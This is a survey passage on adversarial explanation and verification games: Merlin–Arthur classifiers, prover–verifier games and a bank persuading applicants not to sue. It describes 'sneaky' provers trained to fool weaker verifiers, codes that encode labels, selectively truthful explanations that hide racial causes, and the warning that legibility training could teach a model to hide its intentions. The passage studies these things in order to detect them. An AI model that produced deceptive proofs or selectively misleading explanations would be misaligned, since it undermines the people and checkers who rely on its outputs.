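Small features of handwritten digits recur often enough for researchers to estimate their precision directly. Wäldchen and colleagues trained classifiers to tell 2s from 4s and 6s from 9s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. In one example, 13 images contained the pixels that Merlin had sent for a 4, and all 13 were 4s. The lower bound on precision was close to the measured value when Merlin could send many pixels but far below it when he could send only a few, partly because Arthur then tended to give up on one of the two digits.

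To calculate the bound, the researchers had to assume that κ and α were close to 1. The measured precision never fell below the bound, which supports the assumption for these digits. They say the assumption needs testing on more datasets.

They also trained Merlin and Arthur on five digits without Morgana. Arthur made few mistakes even with very few pixels, but the pixels on their own contained little information about the digit. With Morgana in the game, the code disappeared and Arthur made more mistakes. The lower accuracy better reflects the information in the pixels, because a few pixels are often not enough to identify a digit.

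The theory covers only two classes and assumes that each input has exactly one correct class. Three-player training can also be unstable, but the second theorem applies to any snapshot of the three networks, even if they haven't reached an equilibrium, so researchers can pick a good one.

### How hard is it to exploit the loophole?

A dataset with a high κ is dangerous only if Merlin and Arthur can find the features that exploit it. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) studies a pair who know the whole dataset and want to use features with the lowest possible precision while keeping both error rates below set limits.

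He proves that this is NP-hard by turning a known problem into it. The known problem is to find the k points in a network that have the most lines among them. Each point becomes an image outside the class. Each line becomes two images inside the class, which share two features. One feature appears nowhere else, so its precision is 1. The other, uninformative feature also appears in the two outside images at the ends of the line, so its precision is ½. Morgana can fool Arthur on any outside image that contains a feature he accepts. If the soundness limit allows k such images, the most deceptive strategy is to find the k points with the most lines among them and use the uninformative feature for each of those lines.

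Approximating the greatest possible deception, measured as 1 − Pr(M), is also hard. Under a further assumption about finding dense parts of random networks, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor of about m^(1/8) of this maximum, where m is the number of possible features.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because even with m = 100 million possible features, m^(1/8) is only 10, while the gap between the worst possible deception and what one would infer from the error rates can be as large as m. The result also concerns the hardest datasets, and Wäldchen points out that people routinely train classifiers even though that is NP-hard in the worst case too. He still concludes that Merlin's features will be far from uninformative, but a worst-case result can't establish that for any particular dataset. He also makes the more practical argument that a deceptive strategy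 learned on training data would have to work on test data, so an intricate code fitted to particular images would probably fail.

### From pixels to concepts

Merlin–Arthur classifiers that work on pixels do badly on large, varied images, and their explanations can be hard to understand. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pixels with concepts. A pretrained network first describes the image as a list of concepts, such as "small metal sphere". Merlin and Morgana then choose which concepts Arthur sees, 12 for computer-generated scenes and 32 for photographs.

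The table compares their system, NCV, with a pixel version of the game and two classifiers that don't use a game. One classifier is a nonlinear network that uses concepts, and the other is a ResNet, a standard image classifier. CLEVR-Hans contains computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and the other three datasets contain photographs. The figures are percentages, and completeness here is the same as accuracy.

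| Dataset | Pixel game: completeness | Pixel game: soundness | NCV: completeness | NCV: soundness | Concept network: accuracy | ResNet: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 96.59 | 99.99 | 98.92 | 100.00 | 98.13 | 97.87 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 97.61 | 99.88 | 97.89 | 100.00 | 97.83 | 98.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.27 | 96.31 | 83.32 | 99.99 | 79.29 | 81.45 |
| ImageNet-1k | 35.06 | 99.65 | 67.04 | 99.94 | 69.02 | 76.01 |
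| COCOLogic | 42.57 | 97.70 | 75.42 | 97.87 | 70.09 | 65.80 |

Concepts clearly make the game workable for photographs. The high soundness figures are less impressive, because an Arthur who always answers "don't know" would score 100%. The pixel game has 99.65% soundness on ImageNet even though Arthur names the right class only about a third of the time. Soundness also depends on how well Morgana can fool Arthur, and here Morgana is a small network trained alongside the others.

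Some of NCV's lead over the concept network on CIFAR-100 and COCOLogic may come from its inputs. NCV starts from a full list of concept scores, while the concept network gets a list that another method has already shortened. On CLEVR-Hans, where both start from the same concepts, the game changes the result by less than a point.

Turan and colleagues also tested whether the game discourages shortcuts. Irrelevant details, such as a cube's colour, correlated with the class in the CLEVR-Hans3 training images but not in the test images. With no shortcut-free images in training, NCV scored 94.2% on the test, slightly less than the concept network's 95.0%. With 105 shortcut-free images, NCV scored 97.1% and the concept network 94.8%. Morgana can exploit a misleading detail only if some training images show it in the wrong class, which may be why a few clean examples helped NCV so much.

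Turan and colleagues handle more than two classes by applying the precision bound to each class against all the others. They acknowledge that κ and α can't in general be estimated from data. They also can't check precision directly for photographs, because the same combination of concept scores rarely recurs. They therefore use the theory to justify measuring completeness and soundness, but don't calculate a guarantee for their own system.

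### Catching a code after training

Researchers can test a finished selector on a recipient that has never learned its code, instead of training against an adversary. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani et al., 2021) proposes EVAL-X, a separate network that learns to predict the label from any subset of the input. If a selector sends a patch of sea to signal "boat", EVAL-X receives only the sea and can't decode the signal. Accuracy then drops sharply, which shows that the selector was using a code.

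For this to work, the recipient must not be trained on the explanations it will evaluate. *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns about tests that train a new recipient for each explanation method. Such a recipient can learn to infer the label from which parts of the input are missing, and will then give a high score to a method that encodes the label in that pattern.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) traces codes between the selector and the classifier to biased sampling. Even if a feature is unrelated to the class in the original data, the selector may happen to pick it more often for one class, and the classifier then learns a correlation that exists only in the selections. The method uses an attacker to search for such correlations and trains the classifier not to rely on them. In tests on six text and two graph datasets, it did better than other recent selection methods and at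 least as well as Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model.

An explanation can encode f's label and still pass EVAL-X's check. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes two ways to write such an explanation, neither of which uses information about how f reached its output. The first is to query EVAL-X and pick words that make it predict the label, which worked for explanations of 50 words or more. The second is to pick words that are much more common in texts with that label, which worked for explanations of 10 to 100 words.

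Words of the second kind pass because they are real evidence for the label, so Morgana would not expose them either. She can seldom find "excellent" in a negative review, whatever f relied on. This does no harm in a Merlin–Arthur classifier, since Arthur sees only the selected words and has to base the decision on them. But if a lender trained Arthur to reproduce an existing credit model's decisions, Arthur would be a surrogate. The theorems would then set a minimum for how informative Merlin's features are about those decisions, but the credit model might have made the decisions for other reasons.

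## Prover–verifier games: answers that a weaker recipient can check

In a Merlin–Arthur classifier, the honest player can only point to part of the input, but a language model (the prover) can write out an argument, such as the steps of a calculation, for a weaker model or a person (the verifier) to check. Right answers should convince the verifier (completeness), and wrong ones should not, even when a "sneaky" prover argues for them as well as it can (soundness).

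Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced a version for neural networks. The verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question, and the prover always argues for "yes". Their penalties are

- verifier: −log(probability it gave to the right answer)
- prover: −log(probability the verifier gave to "yes").

The players want the same thing when the right answer is "yes" and opposite things when it is "no".

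### Why the verifier moves first

In this game, a player moves by committing to a strategy. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the prover has a valid proof only if the claim is true. The prover can either be open, sending the proof when it has one and saying so when it doesn't, or always send the same empty message.

Suppose the prover moves first. If it is open, the verifier's best reply is to be certain every time, so it gives "yes" a probability of 0 for false claims and the prover's penalty is infinite. If the prover sends only empty messages, the verifier can do no better than 50%, and the penalty is 1 (with logarithms to base 2). The prover therefore says nothing useful. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of drowning the news in disinformation. The failure depends on the logarithm in the penalty, since a prover that only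 wanted a high average probability of "yes" would get ½ either way.

If the verifier moves first, it can commit to accepting only valid proofs. The prover's best strategy is then to send a valid proof whenever it has one, and no message will get a false claim accepted.

Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who moves first and when the players learn which problem they face. A verifier that already knows the problem can commit to the right answer and ignore the prover. If both players move at once, they may get stuck ignoring each other, like the players in Lewis's game who never use the cards. The versions in which the verifier moves first, before seeing the problem, are the only ones whose equilibria are exactly the complete and sound pairs of strategies. This theorem assumes that the verifier has a reliable way of checking available.

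In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a blue plus sign, but could look at only part of it. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and trained the prover further to fool it. The verifier still rejected every image without a blue plus, and 99% of them when an optimiser searched directly for the most deceptive message. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none of these images. These figures come from the best of four training runs. "Specificity", the term in the paper's captions, fits them better than "precision", the label in its tables, because precision can't be zero for a verifier that accepts all the true cases.

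### Sneaky solutions to school mathematics

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to written solutions to grade-school math word problems. They worked at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. A single prover network played two roles, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover had to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover had to write incorrect solutions that convinced it.

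Kirchner and colleagues put two conditions on the prover's reward. A solution that fits the prover's role must always get a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, more convincing ones must get higher rewards. For example, the reward could be 1 + v for a solution that fits and 0 for any other, where v is the verifier's score between 0 and 1. A sneaky prover would then receive 1.8 for a wrong solution that scores 0.8, and 0 for any right solution. They prove much the same theorem as Anil and colleagues, assuming that the reward meets these conditions and that provers can produce any solution.

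Training alternated between the players:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using a mixture written by the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned, by reinforcement learning in both roles, to convince this verifier.
3. The new solutions joined the mixture, and both networks started again from their original weights.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3, its arithmetic was correct, but it misread the question and multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75.

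A verifier can also score well without checking any mathematics, by recognising which role wrote the solution. By the end of the first round, a very small classifier could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly, but in the last round it did little better than chance. With a reward that closely followed the theory, the roles stayed easy to tell apart and the verifier did not steadily improve. Penalising every solution with a below-average score, whether right or wrong, worked better, but the theorem does not cover that reward.

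Training also depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced garbled solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if its reader can reliably judge whether it is right. They tested whether solutions written for a small model were also legible to people by collecting 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds per solution and no paper or calculator.

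For comparison, they trained another prover only to get the right answer. It began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and later its text became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones. The helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge at the end of training as the original model's had been. But the game improved accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax.

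The study is better evidence about mistakes than about deception, because its wrong solutions came from provers trained to give correct ones. The finding that the sneaky prover increasingly fooled people comes from an earlier pilot with ten participants, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or tired during that time.

Accuracy and legibility are less closely linked in more recent models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before its answer, from 12 open models. They gave two small models increasingly long portions of each trace and measured how often the small models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 and came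 11th for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking came third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. None of these models had been trained to be legible, so the correlation does not show how much accuracy such training would sacrifice.

In mathematics, helpful traces were also easier for small models to check. When Roytburg and colleagues planted errors in the traces, the correlation between a model's helpfulness score and the precision with which a small model flagged wrong traces was 0.90. For graduate-level science questions, the correlation disappeared once they controlled for length, probably because the small models didn't know the facts.

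### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that part of the tax arose because the prover's reasoning also served as its proof. They suggested training a second model to rewrite the reasoning for the reader. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver for correctness alone and froze it. A translator then turned the solver's text into a solution for the verifier.

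The game again has an honest and a sneaky role:

| Player | A solution fits the role if | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful translator | Its final answer matches the solver's | Convince the verifier |
| Sneaky translator, which knows the true answer | Its final answer is wrong | Convince the verifier |
| Verifier | – | Score right answers 1 and wrong ones 0 |

By Kim and Lee's theorem, equilibria in which the verifier moves first correspond to three properties:

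- **Faithfulness:** the translator's final answer always matches the solver's.
- **Completeness:** the verifier fully accepts every translation with a right answer.
- **Soundness:** the verifier fully rejects every solution with a wrong answer.

Unlike Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness, this one doesn't require the prover to be right every time. If the solver is wrong, a faithful translator repeats the wrong answer and the verifier rejects it.

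In the experiments, the solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama before training | 9.6 |
| Solver | 57.0 |
| Solver with translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation barely reduced accuracy. This is less impressive than it seems, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven, because the prover in that game had no separate reasoning to draw on. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could explain much of the gap.

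Whether the tax has gone depends on whether the translations are legible, which Kim and Lee did not test on people. Their own example raises doubts. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, for a total of 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator works out that 42 books went out yesterday and 126 today, then gives the answer as 168. Its translation is shorter than it was before training, but it no longer includes the addition that justifies the answer. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps and answers 126.

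The theorem permits this because completeness and soundness depend only on the final answer. A verifier that solved every problem itself and ignored the argument would satisfy both. The argument matters only when the verifier is too weak to solve the problem without it, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters can probably add 42 to 126 on its own.

### Proofs in several rounds

A verifier that can ask questions can check claims for which nobody knows a short proof. Suppose a prover claims that two networks of points and lines differ in structure. The verifier secretly picks one at random, shuffles the labels of its points and asks the prover which network it was. A powerful enough prover can always answer correctly if the networks differ. If they are the same apart from their labels, the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 24 times in a row is about 1 in 17 million.

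*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Merlin-Bench, a benchmark that includes this family of problems and 14 others. A language-model agent plays the prover and has ten minutes and one attempt to convince a verifier program. Of the 100 cases, 36 need a single message, 40 follow protocols such as the one above, and 24 use existing tools for checking proofs and software, including Lean.

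| Agent's model | Single message (36) | Interactive protocol (40) | Existing tools (24) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |

In 8 of the 16 interactive cases that GPT-5.6-Sol failed, it found the right method but made mistakes in carrying it out or ran out of time. Strategy advice for the particular case raised GPT-5.6-Terra's score on the interactive protocols from 9 to 22. On a subset of 18 single-message cases, GPT-5.6-Sol solved 12 with tools such as code and 2 without them.

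GPT-5.6-Sol may have a slight advantage, because Shu and colleagues kept a case only if that model could solve it when given the hidden structure and a reference solution. The benchmark also tests only whether agents can prove true claims. The mathematics of the protocols protects against false claims, whether or not the agents are honest.

These verifiers are programs that never slip. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what happens when a person does the checking and sometimes makes mistakes. A language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser tests randomly chosen requirements. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and c the lowest chance that the organiser executes it correctly. Each pass multiplies the evidence by

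1 / [1 − c(1 − q)],

and the organiser accepts when the evidence reaches 1/δ. The chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, whatever the model says.

With ten requirements, one of which may fail, q is 0.9. For a δ of 5%, an organiser who never errs needs 29 passes, so checking all ten requirements once would be quicker. An organiser who may err in 10% of checks needs 32 passes, and the theory then guarantees a true claim only a 3% chance of being accepted, because a single failed check ends the review. Random checks are more useful when each is likely to expose an error. For example, a verifier can test a claimed product of two large matrices by multiplying both sides by a random list of zeros and ones. A false product passes at most half the time, so five correct checks reduce the risk of accepting one to about 3%.

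### Right answers and real reasons

A proof can show that an answer is right without explaining why the model gave it. The librarian's solver might have reached 168 by multiplying 42 by 4, while a translation adds 42 and 126. Both calculations are valid, so checking the translation doesn't reveal which one the solver used. Kim and Lee's "faithfulness" doesn't reveal this either, because unlike faithfulness in the usual sense, it compares only final answers.

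The payoffs in these games do not depend on the prover's reasons. If someone replaced Kim and Lee's solver with a lookup table containing the same texts, the translator would receive the same input and every player would get the same score. The three equilibrium theorems therefore concern only whether answers are right and whether the verifier can tell, as do the 45-second human study and Merlin-Bench. Roytburg and colleagues measure whether a trace helps another model reach or check an answer, which it can do even if it misrepresents how its author got there. Kirchner and colleagues accept the distinction and describe legibility and explainability as complementary. Zhang and colleagues call their aim "verifiability without transparency".

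Evidence about a model's reasons has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of whether its self-explanations predict its other answers, or experiments that alter its internal activations. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's reasoning to look convincing could teach it to hide its intentions. The separate translator in Kim and Lee's system may at least preserve such evidence, because only the translation has to be convincing and an auditor can still read the solver's own working. That working may be hard to follow, and Zhang and colleagues note that even a model's step-by-step reasoning can omit factors that biased its answer.

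Checking whether an answer is correct comes closer to checking the reasons for a decision when the answer is a claim about the model itself. Suppose a bank claims that its model f refuses everyone with a low income, whatever their savings. Whether the claim is true depends on f, and a verifier who can query f needs to find only one approved applicant with a low income to refute it. A prover–verifier game could therefore keep the bank truthful about how f behaves, but only on the claims that somebody tests.

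## Explainers with interests of their own

A bank that says only true things about its model f can still mislead an applicant by choosing which of them to say. Watson and Floridi's biased bank did this when it cited Alice's wealth and omitted her race. Their game excludes such an explainer because Bob wants only to help Alice. At the end of *The Explanation Game*, they propose a version in which Bob competes with a rival, Carol. Bob and Carol would look for explanations that serve opposing interests, and Alice would choose between them.

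### Bob against Carol

Suppose Bob works for the bank and Carol earns a fee if Alice sues. Bob offers the wealth rule to explain why Alice was refused. Carol has an incentive to look for cases where the rule fails, and she finds that f approves poor white applicants. If race had played no part in the refusal, Bob would have had the same incentive to challenge Carol's explanation. Each has an incentive to expose what the other wants to hide, so Alice learns what she needs even though neither is trying to help her.

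This works only if both explainers can query f and Alice can check what they report. Otherwise, Carol will say "race" and Bob will say "wealth" whatever f does, and Alice will learn nothing. Their interests must also conflict on the point that matters to her. For example, two explainers who want to avoid a lawsuit would both leave out race.

Watson and Floridi did not build this game, but later games contain parts of it. Morgana competes with Merlin, for example, but she tries to make a classifier err rather than give a person a second account of a finished model. The challenge game that Asher and colleagues analysed has a winner and a loser but only one explainer, so the applicant has to make the challenges herself.

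### Persuading an applicant not to sue

Without Carol, Alice faces one explainer who would rather she did nothing. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how far such an explainer can influence a fully rational listener who knows the explainer's aims. In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation and must report the result truthfully. An investigation that always finds the truth leads to convictions in 30% of cases. One that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones leads to convictions in 60%, because half of those implicated are guilty, which is enough for the judge to convict them all.

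The bank can use the same method to avoid lawsuits. With the payoffs from the earlier example, Alice sues if she thinks the probability that race caused her refusal is above 1/6. Suppose that every refusal has a single cause, and that everyone knows it is race in 30% of cases and wealth in 70%. Out of 100 applicants like Alice:

1. If the bank explains nothing, all 100 believe there is a 30% chance that race was the cause, so they all sue.
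2. If the bank always gives the true cause, 30 sue.
3. The bank can instead cite finances in all 70 wealth cases and in a share s of the 30 race cases. Anyone who hears "finances" then gives race a probability of 30s/(70 + 30s). This is no more than 1/6 as long as s is at most 7/15, or about 47%.
4. With s at 7/15, the bank cites finances in 70 + 14 = 84 cases and race in 16. Only those 16 applicants sue.

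When the share is exactly 7/15, an applicant who hears "finances" is indifferent between suing and not suing. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the explainer prefers, but a slightly smaller share would remove the tie.

| What the bank says | Applicants who sue | Average payoff per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0.8 |
| The true cause | 30% | 1.5 |
| "Finances" in all wealth cases and 7/15 of race cases | 16% | 0.8 |

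The applicants know the policy and why the bank chose it. But when the bank gives "finances" as the reason, it is true five times out of six, so they cannot do better by rejecting it. On average, they end up exactly as well off as if the bank had said nothing, and the bank gets all the benefit from the explanations. Of the 30 people the bank refused because of race, 14 never sue who would have sued under full disclosure.

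If applicants start with a probability p above 1/6, the lowest share who sue is (p − 1/6)/(5/6). At Watson and Floridi's original prior of 0.5, this is 40%. If p is below 1/6, nobody sues unprompted, so the bank does best by saying nothing.

### What the bank must promise and what it must know

The policy works only if applicants believe that the bank will stick to it. Whenever the bank knows that race was the cause, it would rather cite finances. If it did so every time, that explanation would carry no information, and all 100 applicants would sue. The bank therefore benefits from a rule that stops it from choosing its explanations case by case.

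Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that such commitments are common. The law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the defendant, and schools fix their grading policies in advance. Explanation software can also create a commitment, since a lender may choose the method and settings once and then let the program explain every refusal. The program could then conceal nearly half of the lender's race cases, although no lender would announce a plan to do so.

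The commitment doesn't have to be perfect. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers official reports that the sender can sometimes replace with any message, without the listener knowing. Suppose the bank's program always gives the true cause, but managers can override it at random and cite finances instead. If they override it in 7/15 of cases, the result is the same 16%, but if they do so more often, applicants stop believing "finances" and all of them sue.

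The bank also has to know what applicants believe. If their prior is 0.31 instead of 0.3, applicants who are told "finances" give race a probability of 0.173, just above 1/6, and the number of lawsuits jumps from 16 to 100. The bank can allow for error by planning for a prior of 0.4. It would then cite finances in only 30% of race cases, and 21 applicants would sue if the prior was really 0.3. Robertson finds a similar weakness in the courtroom example when the judge is loss-averse, weighing losses more heavily than equal gains. A prosecutor who underestimates this loss aversion can't persuade the judge at all.

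Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would serve the explainer better, so 16% is the lowest rate the bank can achieve with rational applicants who hold these beliefs. If applicants instead believed whatever the bank told them, the bank could cite finances every time and nobody would sue.

Language models can learn to persuade by trial and error. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) rewarded models for changing another model's opinion on a disputed claim. Training made even a model with 3 billion parameters substantially more persuasive, including with recipients it hadn't been trained on. The experiments used debate topics, so they don't show how well a model could steer someone by explaining a credit decision.

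### Many explanations and one party choosing

The persuasion game assumes that each refusal has one true cause. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that a complicated model's output rarely has a single true reason, so the provider chooses among many explanations that fit equally well. This does little harm when everyone wants the same thing, as in debugging or scientific research. But a bank that expects a legal challenge will choose an explanation that is hard to contest.

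They support the claim with several experiments:

- Four methods gave markedly different explanations of the same model's prediction about the same person. SHAP assigned a large share to the first of 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most weight to the ninth.
- On German credit data with 20 features, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
- On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions were the same.

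The provider often chooses the reference group too, and that choice can affect whether an explanation mentions a borrower's income at all. Researchers have also shown that popular explanation methods can be manipulated, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

The methods disagree partly because they answer different questions. Bordt and colleagues accept this but reply that the provider still chooses the question. However, a regulator could choose it instead. If f uses race as an input, the question "would f have approved this applicant if only her recorded race had been different?" has a single answer. Their argument is therefore most convincing against rules that require an explanation but let the provider decide what kind.

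Bordt and colleagues also argue that explanations become redundant once anyone can check them. An examiner must be able to query f to test whether an explanation matches it. She can then ignore the explanation and test for discrimination directly, for instance by comparing approval rates on data she chooses. This is good advice for a regulator, but it doesn't help an applicant who can't query f and wants to know what to do next.

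Honest explanations could also make an examiner's work easier. In experiments for *XAudit* (2022), every type of explanation tested significantly reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although the theoretical worst cases remained discouraging. But *XAudit* leaves incorrect explanations to future research, and an examiner has to worry about them when the provider has something to hide.

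### Applicants who act on explanations

Recipients of explanations also have their own interests. Someone who learns how a model works may change her behaviour to get a better result. An insurer might welcome this if she buys a safer car, but not if she lowers her premium without making an accident less likely. She can also lose out if the explanation is misleading.

Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, first posted in 2025, study how to prevent such losses. In their main example, a driver with features x₀ receives a quote f(x₀) and an explanation. She can change her features to x at a cost of c(x₀, x) and apply again. Her utility is then

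−f(x) − c(x₀, x).

A response is non-harmful if it leaves her at least as well off as changing nothing.

If the explanation is a surrogate g, she chooses the change that looks best according to g. Suppose g promises that a tracking device will save her €200, the true saving is €50, and the device costs €100. She expects to gain €100 but loses €50. Vo and colleagues prove that a surrogate can be harmless for every possible cost function only if

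g(x₀) − g(x) ≤ f(x₀) − f(x)

for every x that would really lower her premium. In other words, g must never exaggerate a saving. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because g could satisfy it and still promise a saving from a change that raises the premium.

LIME, SHAP and Taylor expansions, which approximate f by a simple curve near one point, do not satisfy the condition by design. Vo and colleagues tested LIME and Taylor expansions on 100 simulated people, each with a single feature, using the model f(x) = x⁴ − x² + 1, where a lower score is better. Taylor expansions led 49% of them to make themselves worse off, and LIME led 95% to do so.

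This can happen with a straight line. Someone at x = 1 has a score of 1, and f has a slope of 2 there. Suppose moving a distance d has a cost of d²/2. Judging by the line, her best move is two units to x = −1, which should lower her score by 4 at a cost of 2. But f(−1) is also 1, so she bears the cost without lowering her score.

Vo and colleagues instead recommend explanations that propose one specific change and give the exact score it would produce, as counterfactual explanations do. The recipient weighs the improvement against what the change would require of her, and accepts only if she would be no worse off. In their simulations, nobody ended up worse off, even though the recommendations were random.

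Vo and colleagues' main theorem shows that an insurer that rules out harmful explanations can do as well with recommendations as with any other method. If another method leads everyone to non-harmful responses, the insurer can recommend those responses, and people will accept them. The theorem assumes that people with the same features who get the same explanation respond alike. Vo and colleagues suggest that an insurer could ask customers about their preferences first. They also assume that people either follow the recommendation or do nothing.

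The insurer or lender can also choose recommendations to suit itself. On German credit data, Vo and colleagues trained the model and its recommendations together to make predictions more accurate. The F₁ score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.90, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for fixed counterfactual rules. Simulated applicants followed 84% of the recommendations, compared with 100% under the fixed rules.

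"Non-harmful" is a low standard when interests conflict. An insurer could recommend a €100 device that saves €110 and leave out a €20 course that saves the same amount. The biased bank could truthfully tell Alice that she would get the loan if she were rich. Weighing that advice against her costs can't leave her worse off, but she still doesn't learn that being white would also have been enough.

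### What each remedy needs

Competing explainers are one way to deal with a self-interested explainer. Others are independent audits, cryptographic proofs and legal duties.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Competing explainers | Opposed interests, access to f, claims that the recipient can check | Who pays the rival |
| Auditor with query access | The right to run f on inputs of the auditor's choice | Causes outside f, such as how race affects income |
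| Cryptographic proof | A public commitment to one model and a precisely defined method | Whether the method gives useful explanations |
| Legal duty | A clear standard and someone to enforce it | Whether an explanation is true, unless someone checks |

An auditor would undo the bank's persuasion policy by querying f with a different race for each refused applicant. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that collecting decisions and explanations is much less effective. In their framework, an explanation is a region around the applicant and a simple rule for predicting f within it. The auditor sees only the decisions and explanations for a random sample of people, and has to estimate how often the rules are too inaccurate.

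This requires several people in the same region, and regions become tiny as the number of features grows. If a region covers half the population on each of 20 independent features, it contains about one person in a million. In a sample of 10,000, fewer than one applicant in 100 would share a region with anyone else. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't audit explanations of this kind in typical high-dimensional cases, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Even a successful audit would show only that the rules match f, and an accurate rule can still mislead.

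A bank that wants to keep its model secret could use a cryptographic proof instead. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, developed one for LIME:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to the model's weights. Like a sealed envelope, it hides the weights but prevents the bank from changing them later.
2. The applicant sends her data and a random number. The bank combines this with a random number it has already committed to, and uses the result to generate LIME's altered copies of her application. Neither side can control which copies come up.
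3. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it ran the agreed method on the committed model but reveals nothing more about the weights.

For neural networks and standard LIME, the proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. Yadav and colleagues saved time by using the proof to verify that LIME's fitted formula was optimal instead of repeating the whole calculation.

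The proof prevents the bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, but it does not show that LIME or its settings were good choices. It also would not necessarily deter the bank in the persuasion game. If the bank could prove that it had followed its 84-to-16 policy, applicants would have the assurance that makes the policy work.

### Legal duties to explain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. A recital, which is not binding as the articles are, also mentions a right to an explanation. Bordt and colleagues concluded in 2022 that there was no general right to an explanation and that the Court of Justice would have to settle how far the duty to inform went.

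The court did so in February 2025, in a case about a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It ruled that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, played in a decision.

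These rights still let the provider choose which explanation to give. A lender can truthfully tell Alice, "You would have got the loan if you were rich", which explains how different data would have changed the result. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, object to legal duties that lenders can meet with explanations of this kind. They argue that explanations produced after the fact are not unique, may not give the actual reasons for a decision, and are a poor guide to action. They want lawmakers to consider interpretable models instead, and to accept openly that these are sometimes less accurate. Canada's Bill C-27, which they discuss, would have required organisations to give "the reasons or principal factors" behind a prediction, but it lapsed in January 2025.

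The 2025 ruling provides a way to check a lender's explanation. If a lender claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The authority or court can then compare the lender's explanation with the information it wanted to withhold.

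## People as recipients: questions, dialogue and understanding

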